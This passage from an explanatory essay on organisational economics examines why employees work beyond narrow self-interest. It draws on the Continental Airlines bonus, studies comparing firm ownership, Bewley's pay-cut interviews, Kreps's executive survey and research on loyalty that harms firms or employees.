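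Complementary effort may be part of the answer. If a plane can leave only when the slowest crew has finished, one crew's hurry is wasted unless the others hurry too. People then have more reason to work hard when they expect their colleagues to do the same. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) favour this explanation for a similar result in a field experiment with 193 shops. A team bonus in randomly chosen shops raised sales by 3%, and peer pressure seemed to do little to overcome free riding. But those shops had about seven employees each, so a member's own share of the reward was not negligible, whereas at Continental it was.

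Long-standing loyalty is an unlikely explanation. INSEAD's *Continental Airlines* (2009), a teaching case on relational contracts, describes a company close to its third bankruptcy with cynical and demotivated employees. But the bonus may have changed what they focused on. When a cheque depends on punctuality, 35,000 people are reminded every month which of their many tasks matters most, an effect Simon attributed to the cognitive side of identification.

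Some of the improvement was not real. The government counted a flight as late only if it arrived at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Forbes and colleagues found that Continental planes on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late took about 13% less time to reach the gate after landing than those on course to be less than ten minutes late. Staff hurried some of these planes and misreported the arrival times of others.

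Trans World Airlines, which introduced a similar bonus in 1996, showed the same pattern. Airlines without a bonus did not, and neither did three airlines that later offered bonuses their staff had little hope of earning. Airlines value their punctuality ranking enough to advertise it, and employees at all these companies could have helped their employer in the same way, but they did so only where they stood to gain. Announcing a goal did not by itself change their behaviour, so attention cannot explain everything either.

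### Companies, charities and the state

Simon argued in 1990 that business and government do not depend entirely on selfish motives to work well, partly by comparing types of organisation. Employees of a large company keep little of its profit, so they are in much the same position as those of a charity or public agency. If the profit motive were what made organisations work, companies should be far more efficient than charities and public agencies, but Simon thought they differed little.

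Later research supports him in some industries. A 2001 study by Frank Sloan and colleagues found that elderly patients in American hospitals did about equally well whoever owned the hospital, but that Medicare, the government's insurance, paid more for those in profit-making ones. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes. In 40 of them every statistically significant difference in quality favoured non-profit homes, while only three consistently favoured profit-making ones.

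William Megginson and Jeffry Netter, however, surveyed research on privatisation in 2001 and concluded that private companies are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Simon's claim therefore fails as a general rule. State employees may not be less motivated, though, since politicians often make state companies keep surplus staff or hold down prices.

Even where Simon was right about efficiency, the comparison provides little evidence about loyalty, because charities and companies both supervise their staff, promote some and dismiss others. Economists also have an explanation for the nursing homes based on self-interest. Where families cannot easily check the quality of care, an owner who is not allowed to keep the profits has less reason to lower it.

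A more direct test of Simon's argument is to compare companies that rely on attachment with companies that do not. Kreps describes a study of 154 high-tech start-ups in Silicon Valley by James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan, who asked founders what was meant to bind employees to the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work. Founders in the "Commitment" group expected love for the firm or for co-workers to keep people there, hired for cultural fit and relied on the firm's own norms to control work. Those in the "Autocracy" group relied on money and direct supervision.

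No type of firm clearly outperformed the rest. Commitment firms did slightly better on average, but only about 11 of the 154 firms were of this type, and the founders described their intentions in hindsight. In this small study, money and supervision seem able to replace attachment, which counts against Simon's strong claim that no organisation could survive on them alone. Firms also choose the approach that suits their product and staff, so one that did well with supervision might have done badly relying on attachment, or vice versa.

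### Why managers avoid pay cuts

Employers' beliefs about motivation are worth knowing because employers act on them at some cost. During the recession of the early 1990s, the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union officials and others in the north-eastern United States to find out why firms keep wages up when many people would accept less. He published the results in *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999).

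The efficiency-wage model implies that firms should cut wages in a recession. In the earlier example, a firm had to pay an employee $3,305 a month to stop her from shirking if her next best option was worth $3,000. If a recession reduced that option to $2,700, a wage of $3,005 would be enough, and a firm with selfish employees could save $300 a month on each.

Managers told Bewley that they avoided pay cuts because these would damage morale, and few thought threats were a good way to motivate people. Many preferred to dismiss some employees, who would take their anger with them, rather than cut everyone's pay and live with the resentment. They also said that a pay rise did little for morale in the long run, which is consistent with Gneezy and List's results for typists.

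Morale, as Bewley described it, includes identification with the firm and its aims, but also a mood that encourages good work and a trust that favours to the firm or to colleagues will eventually be returned. Selfish people in a relational contract could have the same trust. Managers also worried that a pay cut would drive away their best staff, who could most easily find other jobs, and that worry has nothing to do with loyalty. The interviews are therefore strong evidence against the idea that fear of dismissal keeps most people working, but weaker evidence that identification keeps them working.

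### What 124 executives said

In 2013 Kreps surveyed executives in a six-week programme at Stanford, and 124 of 158 replied. He asked what best described the source of their own best work, and what best described it for the people who reported to them.

| What best describes the motive | Themselves | Their subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting and exciting work | 33% | 41% |
| Success of the organisation | 33% | 24% |
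| Work that contributes to society | 23% | 14% |
| Pay, promotion and other personal rewards | 11% | 21% |

About 58% of the executives called personal rewards at least "very effective" for themselves, and the same share said so of their subordinates. They differed over which motive to put first.

Kreps doubts that the executives are so much nobler than their staff. He suspects that they flatter themselves and judge the people below them too harshly, a pattern the psychologist Chip Heath found in 1999. The sample could also be unusual, because these executives had chosen to spend six weeks away from home on a course that cost $61,500 the following year. First-year business students who answered a similar survey gave more weight to personal rewards.

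Seniority may explain part of the gap. Among the 23 who were chairs, chief executives or the like, 48% put the organisation's success first for themselves, against 23% of the 22 general managers. That could reflect attachment, but senior executives often own shares or earn bonuses that depend on profit. If a chief executive receives 1% of profit, the repaired invoice template would be worth $50 to her, a thousand times what the clerk received. The question does not distinguish attachment from financial interest.

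### An economist and a psychologist read the answers

Executives tended to choose the same motive for themselves that they thought worked best for their staff. Of those who named the organisation's success as the best motive for their subordinates, 62% also named it for themselves, compared with 33% of all the executives. Kreps has an imaginary economist and psychologist debate the reason. Both accept that organisations differ in which motive they rely on.

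His economist says that people who enjoy being part of a successful team join firms that celebrate teams, and that those firms promote employees who have put the firm's interests first. By the same reasoning, the demands of the job at Beth Israel Hospital, such as telephone calls at three in the morning, drove away nurses who cared less about their patients, rather than making the nurses who stayed care more.

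The psychologist agrees that this happens but thinks that organisations also change people. She relies on self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their motives from what they have done. A nurse who notices that she keeps staying late without a bonus concludes that she must care about her patients, and this belief makes her care more in future. If she were paid a large bonus, she could attribute the late nights to the money, which is one reason psychologists think that paying people to do something can weaken their wish to do it for its own sake.

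The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain this last effect without assuming that people's tastes change. An offer of payment may suggest that the job is harder than it looks, or it may make it harder to show others that one enjoys the work. Kreps finds these explanations ingenious but hard to believe of the nursery-school children in the first psychological studies, who drew less after adults rewarded them for drawing.

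A harder case is a company that Kreps calls Z, which set out to make an opaque industry more transparent. It hired professionals who believed in that mission and paid them less than the market rate. They worked extremely hard, and few left. Then the company hired experienced salespeople on generous commissions. Its staff survey found that the more a department resembled the sales staff and dealt with them, the less satisfied its members were.

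The psychologist thinks the professionals began to doubt their own motives when they saw colleagues who worked for money. The economist thinks they discovered that their managers had wanted money all along. Ordinary resentment at unequal pay would also explain the survey results, so the case cannot show which explanation is right.

Kreps thinks an experiment by Wendy Liu and Jennifer Aaker comes closer. People who were asked first whether they would give time to a charity, and then whether they would give money, donated $5.85 on average. Those asked in the opposite order donated $3.07. Both groups had the same information, so what they learned cannot easily explain the gap. But the order of two questions presumably affects people for only a few minutes, while loyalty to an employer has to last for years.

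Kreps concludes that economists should let preferences change, rejecting Stigler and Becker's rule that they should avoid doing so whenever they can. Economists usually defend utility by saying that people choose as if they were maximising something, but Kreps points out that this defence covers only choices made at one time. Assuming that the same preferences persist for years requires further conditions that are even less realistic. He therefore considers a simple model with changing preferences better than an elaborate one with fixed preferences.

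If people merely sort themselves into firms that suit them, a firm can have loyal employees only by finding them, and it must compete with other firms for a limited supply. If organisations also shape people, a firm can create or destroy loyalty. Both readings predict that loyal people work at firms that value loyalty, so a survey like Kreps's, taken at a single point in time, cannot show which is right. A researcher would have to follow people from before they joined and see whether they changed.

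### How much identification predicts

Psychologists have measured identification in thousands of employees by asking, for example, whether they say "we" when they talk about their company. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 96 samples, Michael Riketta found that identification had a correlation of 0.17 with how well people did their assigned work and 0.35 with extra effort, such as helping colleagues without being asked.

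These links are modest. A correlation of 0.17 means that about 55% of employees with above-average identification also perform above average, compared with 50% by chance. For extra effort the figure is about 61%. This difference fits Simon's argument, since pay and supervision already secure much of the assigned work, while extra effort depends more on the employee.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Eun-Suk Lee, Tae-Youn Park and Bonjin Koo also found that people who identify with their organisation do better work and put in more extra effort. Identification predicted this behaviour even after accounting for general attitudes such as job satisfaction. The links were stronger in collectivist cultures, where people think of themselves more as members of groups.

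A correlation does not show which came first. Employees who do well may come to identify with a company because it praises and promotes them. In many studies the same person also reports both her attachment and her helpfulness. Someone who likes to think well of herself, or is in a good mood that day, will rate both highly, which raises the correlation even if she never helps anyone.

Studies that follow people over time reduce the first problem. In 2008 Riketta combined 16 studies that had measured performance and job attitudes more than once. The attitudes were satisfaction and commitment to the organisation, which is closely related to identification. With earlier performance held constant, employees whose commitment was one standard deviation higher later performed about 0.08 standard deviations better. Earlier performance did not predict later attitudes. Attachment therefore seems to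 improve ordinary performance slightly.

### Loyalty that does harm

Extra effort for an employer is not always good. An engineer who hides a fault that would cost her company $2 million to fix is also going beyond her job description. If she has the same profit share as the billing clerk, hiding the fault brings her $20. If she also has a 2% chance of being found out and losing a career worth $500,000 to her, her expected loss is $10,000. A selfish engineer would report the fault, just as a selfish clerk would go home on Friday.

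This makes wrongdoing on an employer's behalf an unusually good sign of loyalty, provided that the employer does not reward it. Employers often do reward it, since a manager may hint at promotion, or a sales target may leave staff to choose between cheating and losing their jobs. The misreported arrival times at Continental helped the company, but employees misreported them only when a bonus was within reach, so narrow self-interest explains the misreporting better than loyalty does.

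In 2010 Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell asked employees whether they would do such things as misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. Identification with the organisation predicted the answers only among people who also believed strongly in returning favours. These people may have felt that they owed their employer something, or they may have expected to be repaid, which would make this a relational contract rather than loyalty. The survey also relied on what people said they would do, and some who would lie for their company would presumably not admit it.

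Loyalty can also harm loyal employees. Company Z paid its professionals less than they could easily have earned elsewhere. In Besley and Ghatak's terms this was a fair bargain, because the mission was part of the professionals' reward. It stopped looking fair once the salespeople arrived and their pay showed what the company was willing to give others.

In experiments published in 2023, Matthew Stanley and his co-authors tested whether managers look for loyal people to exploit. Nearly 1,400 managers read about John, a fictional employee of a company with a tight budget, and said how willing they would be to give him extra unpaid hours and tasks. They were more willing if the description called him loyal than if it called him honest or fair. Managers also thought John more loyal if he had a record of accepting unpaid work, so agreeing to it could lead to further requests.

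The managers' answers fit the narrow account of self-interest poorly. A selfish John would do unpaid work only if he expected something in return later, whatever his reputation, so managers who believed that everyone was selfish would have had no reason to single out the loyal one for it. But John was invented, and managers might hesitate if they had to face a real employee.
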